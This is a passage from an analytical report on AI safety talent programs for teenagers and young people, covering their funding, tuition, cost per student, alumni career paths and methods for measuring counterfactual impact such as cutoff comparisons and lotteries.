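Carina Initiatives then agreed to fund Leaf through summer 2026 and has since become the "multi-year anchor funder" of both Leaf and Non-Trivial, according to the two programs. ESPR credits Carina's grant with keeping FABRIC's camps free.

Carina Initiatives has a different purpose from the donors it replaced. It describes its goal as a better system for developing mathematical talent in the United States, one that sends "more kids from more communities" to the frontiers of science and technology, and doesn't mention AI or existential risk. This may reassure parents who were uneasy about the earlier donors. It also gives the programs a reason to emphasize mathematics and to recruit in America. Leaf became a US nonprofit and started admitting American students around the time Carina began funding it, although Leaf had wanted to expand abroad since 2024. Carina also pays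 for camps in Somerset, so it evidently doesn't insist on American students.

Carina may not pay for everything that matters to a funder who cares mainly about AI risk. If Leaf had to choose between its mathematics course and its AI course, the mathematics course would better fit Carina's stated goal. A smaller donor could fund the AI course specifically, or a safety researcher's time at a camp.

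### How Leaf's tuition works

Leaf began by asking parents for donations. After its early 2024 courses, parents gave £5,600, or 19% of the cohort's cost of about £30,000. Leaf expected donations to cover between 10% and 40% of costs in future.

Sliding-scale tuition raised far more. Parents paid $45,000 for the winter 2026 courses, about $10,000 more than the courses cost to run, and $59,000 for the summer courses, about $18,000 more than they cost to run. If 60% of the 368 students enrolled that winter paid something, the average payment among them was about $204, compared with $1,400 at Inspirit AI for a similar number of hours.

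These surpluses account for only the costs of running a particular cohort, not the organization's other expenses, so they don't mean that Leaf can do without donors. But Leaf can now add cohorts without a new grant for each one.

Leaf promises "free access if needed" in its 2026 flyer, but in practice it gave a free place to every family that asked. A parent with a modest income might read "if needed" and expect to have to prove financial need. "Free to anyone who asks" would be about as short and more accurate.

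### What a student costs

Programs report their costs in ways that make comparison difficult. The table shows each total divided by the number of students, with pounds converted to dollars at the exchange rate in Leaf's appeal.

| Program | Total cost | Students counted | Cost per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf, early 2024 | About £30,000 | About 120 completed Fellows | £250 (about $320) |
| Leaf, winter and summer 2026 | About $76,000 | 684 certificates | $111 |
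| Non-Trivial, both stages, 2026 | About $300,000 | 542 completions | $554 |
| SPARC, 2026 | $100,000–150,000 | About 30 students | $3,300–5,000 |
| ESPR, early grant | $170,000 a year | About 40 students | $4,250 |

For its 2024 figure, Leaf divided the whole cost among its Fellows, the students with full places. Many others finished with less support, and Leaf also calculated a cost of £40 per student counting all completions. It later revised the cost per Fellow down to £199. The same analysis put the cost per "highly engaged EA" at £1,237, which suggests that Leaf counted about one Fellow in six as highly engaged. Parents may care more that Leaf used this measure than about the amount.

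The 2026 figure of $111 per certificate leaves out Leaf's permanent staff and other overheads. Leaf appealed for $90,000, mostly to pay its managing director and part-time contractors. Adding this as a rough estimate of these overheads would raise the 2026 cost to $243 per certificate.

Leaf has also become cheaper for donors, partly by changing what students get. In summer 2025, it taught about twice as many students as the year before at half the net cost to donors, or about a quarter of the cost per student. Parents' contributions explain part of the drop. Leaf had also planned to replace discussion groups of about five with seminars of 10 to 30. It reported similar feedback and outcomes, but quiet students may speak very little in the largest seminars.

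Non-Trivial's cost per completion counts most Fellows twice, because they also completed its first stage. The $300,000 total for 2026 comes to about $720 for each of the 417 students who finished that stage. If the first stage is treated only as a way to choose Fellows, the cost is $2,400 for each of the 125 who finished the Fellowship. Non-Trivial put the cost of adding another 100 Fellows at about $360,000, or $3,600 each. It isn't clear whether the 2026 total includes the $63,000 in project grants and scholarships. If it doesn't, the cost per completion rises to about $670.

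A camp's cost doesn't include the time that instructors donate, so a new camp that had to pay a dozen experts for ten days would spend much more than SPARC does. The ESPR figure is a grant amount rather than an audited cost, but it falls within SPARC's range.

The cost of a camp looks lower when measured by the hour. A place at SPARC costs up to $5,000 for about 27 hours of seminars, or $185 an hour. Spread over 11 days with 15 waking hours each, it costs $30 an hour, which is the fairer figure if conversations at dinner matter as much as the organizers think. By that measure, a camp costs about five times as much per hour as Leaf, which estimated its cost in early 2024 at £5.15 (about $6.60) per hour of direct engagement. A funder has to decide whether living with researchers and other students is worth the difference.

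### Who pays, who can attend and who has influence

Free places are best for access, particularly at camps. If a camp for 30 students costs $150,000 and 40% of the students pay nothing, the families of the other 18 each have to pay more than $8,300. Few talented students come from families that could easily afford this. The same calculation gives a fee of about $158 for Leaf's winter courses, so charging tuition is realistic for an online course, but it would change who attends a camp.

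Even a sliding scale may deter some families. About 40% of Leaf's winter families took a free place, but Leaf does not know how many others saw the word "tuition" and never applied. It could find out by advertising the course as free in some schools and with sliding-scale tuition in others, then comparing applications.

Fees make a program less dependent on donors and give families some influence, because parents can stop paying for a course they dislike. Families taught by Good Ventures' grantees did not have that option. But parents may value help with university applications more than a difficult class on AI risk, and a program that needs their money will be tempted to offer more application help and less teaching on AI risk.

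Corporate sponsors have their own interests. SPARC's $120,000 from trading firms is at least 80% of what the camp costs. SPARC is right to look for other funders, since students would reasonably wonder why only firms that use mathematics to trade were paying for a camp about using it to understand the world. Leaf considered asking partner organizations to sponsor its courses in return for sending them applicants and promising students. An organizer who does this has a financial reason to recommend whichever partner pays most, and should at least tell students which partners pay.

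Relying on a single large donor is the simplest arrangement, because the organizer writes one application and can keep every place free. But it carries the same risk that Good Ventures' departure exposed. If Carina's priorities changed, Leaf, Non-Trivial, ESPR and PAIR could all lose their main donor at once. Organizers can ask a large donor to agree in advance to give a year's notice or a final grant that covers a year's costs. They can also save any tuition surplus until it covers one more cohort, which for Leaf would cost about $40,000 plus staff salaries at 2026 prices.

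## Helping alumni into AI safety work

Alumni who want to work on AI safety can lose touch with the field in the years between a program and a first job. The usual route goes through an alumni community, a university group and one or two research programs, though many people skip a step.

### Staying in touch after the program

Leaf and Non-Trivial send alumni monthly newsletters, which get more than 2,000 clicks a month on jobs, fellowships and similar openings. Staff also suggest specific openings to individuals. Leaf and Non-Trivial report more than 1,500 of these referrals in 2026, plus hundreds more through Discord posts.

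The 1,500 figure counts suggestions, and one keen graduate may have received a dozen. The two programs don't report how many suggestions led to an application or an offer. If one in 50 led to a place, the total would be 30 places, an excellent result for a few minutes' work per suggestion, but if only one in 500 did, the total would be three. Organizers can find out by asking alumni a few months later whether they applied and what happened.

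Working as a facilitator keeps alumni involved for longer, and some take on senior roles. Long-time facilitators now lead Leaf and train Non-Trivial's staff. The job also gives alumni a manager who can describe their work to an employer. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The interviewees trusted a reference from someone who had worked directly with a candidate more than credentials, interviews or even publications. General praise didn't help much because, as one interviewee said, every professor says their students are brilliant.

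An organizer writing a reference should say how quickly and independently the facilitator works, and how they compare with other facilitators. Even a very good reference from a course for teenagers has limited value, because employers give the most weight to references from AI safety researchers they already know.

### University groups

The people alumni meet at university often influence whether they stay interested in AI safety. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four biggest influences on their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that a quarter named a university group, more than named any other influence.

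The same post includes nine people's accounts of how they entered the field, and university groups or their members played a part in at least seven. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, remembers that members of Harvard's AI safety group "made sure to bump me to apply to things". Adam Kaufman met Buck Shlegeris at one of that group's retreats. Kaufman then joined MATS to do research at Redwood Research, the AI safety organization Shlegeris runs, and took time off from his degree to stay there. The post's author picked these people because they had succeeded, so their accounts can't be used to estimate how often such groups help.

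Anchorage Daily News (2023) counted about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe where AI safety groups had recently appeared. Donors have spent heavily on these groups. Open Philanthropy's fellowship for undergraduate leaders paid up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $100,000 for the group's expenses.

Groups can still vanish quickly when their organizers leave. When Hazem Hassan arrived at the University of Pennsylvania and joined the effective altruism group's Slack, "there was nobody", he told 34th Street Magazine. The previous organizers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. Other organizers leave because they dislike recruiting. Crystal Lin quit as co-president of the group at the University of Toronto, saying she "didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt".

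The benefits are also concentrated at a few universities. Open Philanthropy surveyed 217 people in 2020, most of them working on or interested in protecting the long-term future. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for 40% to 55% of the impact respondents credited to local and university groups. Alumni who go elsewhere may find a weak group or none.

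Organizers can help by introducing each student to a specific person before the first term starts. Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni have had roles in groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley, Bristol, Edinburgh and Warwick, so at those universities someone who took the same course can make the introduction. For students at other universities, an online research program may be the best substitute.

### Research programs and the first job

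SPAR's *Research program for AI risks* describes a program that fits around a degree. It pairs aspiring researchers with professionals for three months of remote work, at five to 20 hours a week, and ends with a Demo Day where students present to AI safety organizations. SPAR came out of student groups. In 2023, its organizers at the University of California credited Stanford's AI alignment group with much of the design and the name.

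MATS is full-time and much harder to enter. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, or 5.5%, according to a MATS analysis. MATS says the autumn cohort that followed lasted ten weeks, paid $5,000 a month, and covered housing, meals and travel. The summer cohort suits most undergraduates better, because the autumn one ran from late September to early December and they would have needed to take leave.

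MATS says about 80% of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In its 2025 alumni survey, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with helping them make connections, and 21 with getting them a reference from their mentor. For many alumni, the program seems to have helped as much by making them known to employers as by teaching them.

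There may be too few jobs for everyone who gets this far. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Żurek thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. MATS Research found the same problem among employers. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so even organizations with money to hire choose people who need little supervision.

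AI is making this harder for beginners. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written badly designed code and tell it what to fix, while juniors often accept the code as it is. The organizations MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years. Students who take a course at 16 in 2026 will mostly start looking for jobs at the end of that period or later.

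Organizers should tell students this before encouraging them to plan a career around AI safety research. They can also help students practice the skills employers expect to keep needing, above all choosing promising questions and dropping bad ones. Students interested in policy need to learn how governments work, and an internship in a legislator's office will teach them more than writing another policy proposal at home. A degree that is also useful outside AI safety gives students other options if a career in the field doesn't work out.

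### How many alumni have reached the field

More than 40 Leaf and Non-Trivial alumni have a named role at an EA or AI safety organization. The share of alumni depends on who is counted as one.

| Group | Size | 40 alumni as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni whose paths the programs have mapped | More than 500 | About 8% |
| Graduates of the main programs in 2026, plus two earlier cohorts | About 1,060 | About 4% |
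| The same graduates, plus those who finished lighter programs in 2026 | About 2,560 | Under 2% |

The second row adds the 2026 graduates (684 from Leaf and 125 from Non-Trivial) to the 132 Non-Trivial Fellows of 2024 and about 120 Leaf Fellows from early 2024. It leaves out several other cohorts, so the true share of all graduates is probably below 4%. The 8% is probably also too high, because alumni who stay in the field are easier to trace. But most of the 2026 graduates are still at school or have just left, so neither figure can be used to predict how many will eventually work on AI safety.

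A "named role" can be a staff job, a fellowship or a position organizing a student group. The organizations include Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which work on AI, but also Giving What We Can and ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe. The number of alumni with a paid job in AI safety must be below 40, perhaps far below. A funder who cares mainly about AI can ask the programs to count jobs separately from fellowships and volunteer roles, and AI safety separately from other causes.

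### Three routes from a camp or fellowship

Neel Nanda's career is the best documented, and he described it for *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Nanda found LessWrong and effective altruism at 14 through the online novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He attended ESPR at 17 or 18, where he learned ideas about ambition and clear thinking and got to know people in the community. At Cambridge he made friends through the effective altruism group, but he still expected to go into finance and found AI safety "kind of weird and vague".

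In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him to gather information instead of waiting until he was certain. The adviser also connected him with people in the field, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to ask about their work. After graduating, he nearly took a job at the trading firm Jane Street, then decided to spend a year on three AI safety internships. He thinks the first was "kind of useless" in terms of impact and the third was a poor fit. But he learned from the year that he had realistic job options, and Anthropic then hired him. There he discovered that he was very good at interpretability, which he now works on at Google DeepMind.

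Nanda took about four years to get from the camp to that first job, and he could have dropped out of the field at several points. ESPR was one of several influences, and he was already reading about these ideas when he arrived. Organizers could learn most from the call in his second year. Camps can offer alumni a similar conversation just before they apply for internships, when a trading firm may be about to make them an offer.

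Samuel Ratnam, the Non-Trivial facilitator who became an alignment researcher, moved into AI safety work faster. He was also an Atlas fellow, and told 34th Street that Non-Trivial left him "AI safety–pilled". He now lives in a shared house for people in AI safety. Living with others in the field can help someone through a difficult start in research, but leaving the field would also disrupt his home and friendships.

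Evan Osgood, another Atlas fellow, has kept a wider range of interests. At Penn, he researches prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. He is also chief data officer of a nonprofit that helps Ukrainian refugees leave the country safely. Osgood is still an undergraduate, so it's too early to say which kind of work he will choose.

SPARC's alumni are harder to trace, and the account by Chen describes no move toward AI safety.

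### When people in the field first met these ideas

Programs for teenagers have played a small part in bringing people into the field so far. Only seven of the 329 people in Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey named ESPR among their top four influences, and six named Atlas. Some of these respondents may have been staff at the programs. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI for 80,000 Hours, was teaching at Atlas when he met a fellow teacher who later recruited him.

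Still, seven is a respectable number for a small camp, and MATS had six. The survey mostly captured what influenced people between 2020 and 2022, when Atlas was new and Non-Trivial had barely started. It probably overstates the influence of every program on the list, since Coefficient Giving funded many of them and found some respondents through them.

Many more teenagers hear of effective altruism or related ideas, such as existential risk, than attend a program. In Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey, the median respondent first heard of these ideas at 20, but Rose reports that 27% were 18 or younger and 9% were 16 or younger. Personal contact was the most common introduction. Others came through websites, books and blogs, and only one respondent mentioned a secondary school class.

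Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what the best age to first hear would have been. The average answer was about 16, four years earlier than the typical respondent had heard. Many wished they had known before choosing what to study at university. Rose found that five people wished they had heard two to four years later, and three of them had first heard at 18 or younger.

Like the 2019 EA Survey, this one missed almost everyone who heard about these ideas at 16 and drifted away. Respondents may also remember their teenage selves as more receptive than they were. Rose considered bias in respondents' memories and self-image, and still became more optimistic about high school outreach. That optimism seems reasonable for students already looking for these ideas, as some respondents were at 16, but the survey provides little evidence about other students.

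Newer studies mostly begin later, with fellowships. Thomas-Walters describes Chris Clay's collection of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships, the largest of its kind, and MATS's 2025 survey asked what alumni did after the program. MATS and SPAR could collect data on earlier programs by asking applicants which ones they attended before university. A single MATS cohort drew 2,200 applicants, so the answers would soon show how many come from camps and courses for teenagers, and whether those applicants are more likely to get in.

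### Alumni who join AI companies, trading firms and startups

Some alumni may use their skills to make AI more powerful, but none of the figures from Leaf and Non-Trivial show how many. SPARC tells donors that its alumni have founded "high valuation companies" and published notable research, but doesn't name the companies or say whether any of them build AI.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 78% were doing alignment research and one person (1.4%) was working on AI capabilities, though alumni working on capabilities may have been less willing to reply. MATS later listed three people in the capabilities category, including two who had replied too late to be counted in the statistics. Only one clearly fit the category, a member of Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on the stage of training that gives a model most of its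 general abilities. Another described their work at Anthropic as "alignment and pretraining", and the third was developing startups meant to improve safety.

The 2025 survey is even less clear. Depending on the cohort, it reports 50% to 100% of respondents at leading AI companies and 83% to 100% at AI safety organizations. The two categories must overlap, so the figures don't show how many of the people at those companies work on safety.

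People disagree about whether a job on a capabilities team should count as a failure, partly because the programs began with different goals. SPARC's founders wanted the people who build AI to understand its effects on society, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Jacob Steinhardt*. By that standard, a thoughtful alumnus who builds AI is a success. Open Philanthropy wanted some of the young people it supported to join top AI companies and push for change from inside, according to the Anchorage Daily News.

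Making a commercial model safer without making it worse at coding or following instructions requires experienced engineers who know the company's systems. MATS Research found that companies mostly fill these jobs from their existing staff. An alumnus who joins an AI company as an ordinary engineer may therefore be better placed to do this work a few years later than one who stayed outside.

Others would rather alumni stayed away from these companies. One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* hoped that few recent recruits would take jobs at labs and called this "a plus not a minus". If advanced AI is dangerous, a talented engineer who speeds it up does harm even with good intentions. The hope of changing a company from inside also weakens as the engineer comes to depend on the salary and on colleagues who think the work is fine.

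The number of alumni who take safety jobs isn't enough to tell whether a program does more good than harm, because that also depends on how many work on capabilities and how much harm that work does. Suppose an average safety researcher does one unit of good and an average capabilities researcher does *h* units of harm. A program that sends *s* alumni into safety and *c* into capabilities does more good than harm if *s* is greater than *c* × *h*. In the 2024 MATS survey, about 56 respondents did alignment research and one worked on capabilities, so the harm would outweigh the good only if *h* were above 56. A camp that sent five alumni into each would do net harm if *h* were above one. These calculations assume that none of the alumni would have taken the same job without the program, which is unlikely.

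I think an alumnus's job on a capabilities team should count against a program that raised its money to reduce AI risk, unless the alumnus can point to something they made safer. Joining a company's safety team is different, and programs should report it separately.

Finance is easier to judge. A trader can help AI safety a good deal by donating, and one who gives nothing away does little for it but doesn't make the problem worse. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organization Apollo Research, says that early grants removed his worries about leaving a stable career, and that donors later provided Apollo's starting capital. Programs could ask alumni in finance whether they donate and to what, though many will reasonably decline.

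Startups vary too much to count as a single career outcome. About 10% of MATS alumni have co-founded AI safety startups, while a SPARC alumnus's company could work on almost anything. Alumni surveys should include questions about what the company does and what the alumnus does there.

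## Measuring what the program changed

A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what a student did after it and what the same student would have done without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, so organizers have to estimate it from very similar students who didn't attend. They can't tell from a count of alumni in AI safety jobs how many would have taken those jobs anyway, and the talented teenagers these programs admit tend to do impressive things even without one.

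### What exit surveys can show

Students usually finish these programs happy. The table shows Fellows' ratings of the Non-Trivial Fellowship out of ten, along with the 2026 scores from Non-Trivial and Leaf.

| Question | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would recommend it | 8.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Good use of time | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| Expect to stay in touch with friends from it | 6.3 | 7.5 | – |
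| Helped me take action | – | 9.0 | – |
| Gave me confidence I could make a difference | – | 9.2 | – |

These scores help an organizer run the program. For instance, friendship was the weak point in 2023, and it improved the next year. But the scores don't show whether the program changed what students did afterward, because a student can enjoy eight weeks with a good mentor and then do what they would have done anyway.

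Leaf asks about change more directly. On a scale from 1 to 10, its winter 2026 students rated the change in their career plans at 5.1 on average, up from 4.7 in the previous cohort. That is slightly below the scale's midpoint of 5.5, so the typical change was moderate. These students arrived less set on one degree than the previous cohort, so the average could have risen even if the teaching was no better. Leaf's other measure of change was whether students' views on global problems had shifted, and 82.5% reported that they had.

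Low response rates make survey answers harder to interpret. Non-Trivial sent an impact survey to 454 former students and heard back from 164, or 36%. Suppose half of those 164 said the program had changed their plans. The true share among all 454 could then be anywhere from 18%, if nobody else's plans had changed, to 82%, if everyone else's had. It is probably nearer 18%, because people who remember a program fondly are more likely to answer its surveys.

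Students may also want to please the people asking. Many hope for a reference, a grant or a place on the next program, and they know the staff will read their answers. An anonymous form reduces this pressure, but then the organizer can't match the answers to what each student does later. An outside researcher can solve both problems by keeping the names and giving the organizer only totals.

Neither remedy accounts for the fact that young people often change their plans without a program. Impact Academy's *Future Academy Impact Evaluation and Retrospective* describes a free six-month program for university students and young professionals, whose average age was 24. At the end, 92% of its fellows said they had changed their careers in ways they expected to do more good. Impact Academy also surveyed the 30 strongest applicants it had rejected, excluding those already deeply involved in effective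 altruism. Fourteen replied, and 71% of them also reported a change for the better. The difference is 21 percentage points, but with so few replies the real effect could easily be zero.

Impact Academy also scored everyone's expected contribution to important problems, from 0 to 10. The fellows' scores added up to 28 before the program and 79 afterwards, an apparent gain of 51. The rejected applicants' scores, scaled up to a group of the same size, came to 46.5. Impact Academy had no earlier scores for them, but if they also started at about 28, they gained 18.5 without the program, which leaves 32.5 as the program's effect. That estimate depends on very few people, since one more rejected applicant scoring a 10 would have cut it by more than 40%. The staff who ran the program also did the scoring, and they admit they were "obviously biased".

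### Leaf's comparison with rejected applicants

Leaf made a similar comparison with teenagers in 2023. Its Changemakers Fellowship was a one-week summer residential program for British students aged 15 to 18, followed by mentorship, according to *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA*. The fellowship had about 50 places and 755 applicants. Before it began, Leaf was optimistic that new features such as the mentorship would keep students engaged longer than in 2022.

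Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf, worked with the researcher Michael Noetel to test this. Three months after the program, they compared students Leaf had accepted with applicants it had narrowly rejected, adjusting statistically for differences between the two groups. *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots* calls the results "disappointing". Harris and Noetel found some positive changes, but fewer than Harris had hoped for given the cost. Harris estimated that the program was about a third as cost-effective as the 2022 residential, even though Leaf had more experience and had spent more time on it. Leaf then stopped planning residential programs indefinitely.

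Harris kept the details in a 50-page internal document, available on request. The public post doesn't give the number of replies, the questions or the size of any effect. The number of replies matters because it affects how small an effect the study could detect. Suppose 50 accepted and 50 rejected students replied, and 30% of the rejected group had taken some useful step, such as joining a further program. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 57% of the accepted group had taken that step. It could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile effect. Three months is also too soon to see which degrees most of these students chose.

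Leaf's decision was still reasonable, because a residential program has to achieve much more per student than an online course to justify its cost. Harris also concluded that some of the most promising participants had already taken part in Leaf's online programs or Non-Trivial, and had gained about as much from those as from the residential.

But Leaf held the residential to a higher standard than the online courses that replaced it, and might still be running the Changemakers Fellowship if it had judged it by exit surveys alone. Its public case for the courses relies on students' own reports of changed plans and views, with no comparison with rejected applicants. In its appeal for 2025 funding, Leaf said that most of its 2024 Fellows had changed their career plans and that data on their later behavior would follow.

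### Comparing students just above and below a cutoff

Narrowly rejected applicants make a much better comparison group than rejected applicants in general. If a program admits everyone who scores at least 80 on its application, students who score 79 and 80 are almost equally promising, but only those with 80 get a place. A sudden jump in later results at a score of 80 is therefore probably due to the program. Economists call this kind of comparison around a cutoff a regression discontinuity design.

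In this invented example, a program has had 2,000 applicants over several years and accepted the 200 who scored 80 or more. Three years later, the organizer checks how many have joined an AI safety group at university.

| Application score | Accepted? | Applicants | Joined a group | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | No | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 60–69 | No | 500 | 40 | 8% |
| 70–77 | No | 200 | 30 | 15% |
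| 78–79 | No | 100 | 18 | 18% |
| 80–81 | Yes | 100 | 22 | 22% |
| 82 and over | Yes | 100 | 38 | 38% |

Of the 200 accepted students, 60 (30%) joined a group, compared with 108 of the 1,800 rejected students (6%). An organizer could truthfully tell donors that alumni were five times as likely to join, and the gap of 24 percentage points would suggest that the program had recruited 48 extra people.

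Most of that gap is not due to the program. Even among applicants who never got a place, those with higher scores were more likely to join. Just either side of the cutoff, the gap is only four percentage points, and differences in scores explain part of that too. Between the 70–77 band and the 78–79 band, the share who joined rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each extra point on the application. Students just above the cutoff scored about two points more than those just below it, which accounts for roughly one of the four percentage points and leaves an effect of about three. If the effect was the same for all 200 accepted students, the program recruited about six extra people instead of 48.

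Even this estimate is very uncertain. With 100 students on each side of the cutoff, chance alone could produce a gap of four points, and the data fit anything from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of 15. The estimate also applies only to students near the cutoff. The strongest applicants might gain more because they can do more with a mentor, or less because they would have found the field anyway.

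Studies of real selective programs have found both large and negligible effects. Students at the competitive public exam schools of Boston and New York do very well, but *The Elite Illusion*, which compared applicants on either side of the admissions cutoffs, found that the schools themselves had little effect. TASO, a British center that studies access to higher education, evaluated a program called K+ at King's College London. Among participants who answered its survey, 94% made a highly selective university their first choice, as did 93% of the comparison group. Non-Trivial's figures on alumni at Ivy League universities can't show the Fellowship's effect without a similar comparison.

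The most encouraging evidence comes from Ignite, a fellowship in which college students work as tutors. It is run by Teach For America, an American nonprofit that recruits graduates to teach. Jung, Robinson and Loeb (2025), in *Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline*, used application records for about 6,000 people to compare those just above and below Ignite's cutoff. Tutoring raised the share who later applied to teach for the nonprofit from 6.7% to nearly 19%. The share rose by 14 percentage points among students outside education degrees but hardly changed among those already taking them.

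That pattern suggests that an introduction to a field most affects people who weren't already heading for it, which strengthens the case for introducing AI risk through a subject like mathematics. Applying for a job is only a step toward a career, but *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) found that people who taught through Teach For America were also more likely to work in education later. Both programs involve far more practical experience than a five-week course, so courses for teenagers probably have smaller effects.

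An organizer who wants to use this method has to keep every applicant's score and stick to the cutoff. If staff admit a student who scored below it because they found the student charming, they make the comparison less fair. Leaf and Non-Trivial each have thousands of applicants a year, so they have plenty of students near the cutoff. But hundreds of the applicants Leaf rejects finish its course on their own. Comparing them with accepted students would measure the effect of calls, mentors and classmates, but not what both groups learned from the readings.

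Yale EA suspected that the applicants it turned down were less likely to get involved afterwards, partly because of the rejection. If so, comparing participants with rejected applicants makes a program look better than it is. A kind letter suggesting what to do next would reduce this problem and help the students too.

### Lotteries

A lottery among near-equal applicants shows the program's effect more clearly than an admissions cutoff does, because places are assigned only by chance.

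The best example is a trial of three free summer programs at an elite technical university in the northeastern United States. The programs served high school students from groups underrepresented in science and engineering. Two were on campus, one for six weeks and the other for one week, and the third ran online for six months with a short visit. In *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline*, Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2024) followed the 2014 to 2016 applicants through college. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* gives the sample size as 2,084 students.

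Each year, the university picked its 600 to 750 best applicants from more than 2,000. In the last two years of the trial, the strongest entered a lottery that gave each one a place in one of the three programs. The rest entered a second lottery, for either the online program or no place. The university could therefore run an experiment without turning away any of its strongest applicants. An organizer who doesn't want to reject anyone by lottery can learn something similar by randomly assigning accepted students to two versions of a course.

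88% of the students without a place went straight to a four-year college. The estimated gain from the programs was only one to four percentage points, which could have been chance. An evaluator who checked only college enrollment would have concluded that the programs did almost nothing. Six years after high school, 52% of the students without a place had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 64% of those offered either campus program and 55% of those offered the online program. The difference for the online program could also have been chance. However, *Residential versus Online* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that all three formats raised six-year graduation rates.

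Cohodes and colleagues think the programs worked mainly by teaching students about college applications, so that more of them went to colleges where most students graduate. The science classes probably mattered less. About a quarter of the students had no parent who had attended a four-year college, and those students had more to gain from this advice than a typical olympiad medalist. An AI safety program could also work in ways its organizers didn't intend, such as by helping a student get into a university with a strong AI safety group, which might then influence the student's career more than the curriculum did.

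In *Mathematics camps*, Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni (2021) studied a three-day camp in the Italian mountains for students aged 14 to 18, which is closer to SPARC or ESPR. Teachers normally choose the best mathematicians in each class. For the study, each teacher named one extra student, and the researchers then removed one student per class at random. This kept the camp full and let them compare 988 participants with 400 other students.

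The three-day mathematics camp made students better at solving problems, especially those that required logic, and students with lower school grades in mathematics gained most. More participants said they would go to university, but the camp had no effect on how many planned to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics. This should worry funders who hope that a broad curriculum will lead students to AI safety, because it suggests that a camp can teach students to think better without changing what they want to work on.

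Lotteries take some organizing. TASO reports that the demands of a trial of British summer schools sometimes delayed the opening of applications at the University of Leeds by up to three months. A small program can avoid most of this by selecting students as usual, then using a spreadsheet to draw the last places at random.

### How many students a study needs

Most camps are too small to measure their own effect in one summer. Suppose a share *p*₁ of students would reach some milestone without the program and a share *p*₂ would reach it with a place. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a lottery needs about this many students in each group:

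*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

| Share without a place | Share with a place | Students needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | About 46 |
| 5% | 15% | About 140 |
| 5% | 10% | About 430 |
| 5% | 7% | About 2,200 |

A camp that filled 15 of its 30 places by lottery would need more than nine years to detect a rise from 5% to 15%. If SPARC, ESPR and PAIR each did the same and pooled their results, they would need about three years. Leaf could detect a rise from 5% to 10% with two cohorts if it filled half its places by lottery. These numbers assume that researchers can find everyone later, so a real study would need more students.

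The comparison has to include everyone who was offered a place, even those who never started or dropped out. Students who earn a certificate have already shown persistence, so comparing only them with rejected applicants would bring back the bias that the lottery removed.

### What a funder can ask for

A funder should agree on the main measures with the organizer before the program starts, so that neither can later pick whichever result looks best. The organizer also needs to ask every applicant for permission to contact them in later years, and to do so before sending decisions, because it's much harder to get permission from a student who has just been rejected.

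| Time since the program | Typical age | What to report for students offered a place and for the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 17 | Subjects and degrees chosen, projects finished, further programs applied to, any harm or regret |
| Three years | 19 | Degree, involvement in university groups, research or policy work |
| Eight years | 24 | Jobs in AI safety, AI capabilities and other fields, and the cost of each additional person in AI safety |

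After one year, a funder can expect a fair attempt to contact both accepted and rejected applicants, but not proof that careers have changed. Cohodes and colleagues offered $25 gift cards for their longer surveys. On the first, 85% to 90% of the students offered a place replied, but only 65% of the others did, so the researchers treated the survey results as suggestive. Getting 65% of rejected applicants to reply is a demanding but realistic target. The organizer should report both response rates and ask students what they have done as well as how they feel.

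By the third year, researchers can check much of this without a survey. Cohodes and colleagues used college records, which covered students who got a place and students who didn't equally well. AI safety programs have no such database, but research programs like SPAR and MATS could check a list of consenting applicants against their own records and return only the totals for each group. A funder that supports several programs can pay for one study of all of them, which would also solve the problem of small camps.

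Eight years after the program, most students will have had time to finish a degree and start work. Suppose a program spent $200,000 on 200 students and 12 of them now work in AI safety, or about $16,700 for each. If eight of 200 similar students who didn't get a place also work in the field, the program added four people at $50,000 each. A funder who knows only the first figure will overestimate the program's effect threefold. Whether $50,000 per person is good value depends on what those four people do.

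Funders who expect advanced AI within a few years can't wait until 2034 for this. Even TASO, which studies these questions full-time, planned to publish the final report on its 2021 summer school trial in 2025 (*Summer school evaluation*). But some of the students needed for a longer study have already applied. The teenagers Leaf accepted and narrowly rejected for the 2023 residential are now mostly 19 or 20. Leaf planned to start tracking in 2026 which universities, careers and causes its alumni choose. If it still has permission to contact the rejected applicants, it could send both groups the same short survey and find out whether the disappointing result it got after three months still holds after three years.
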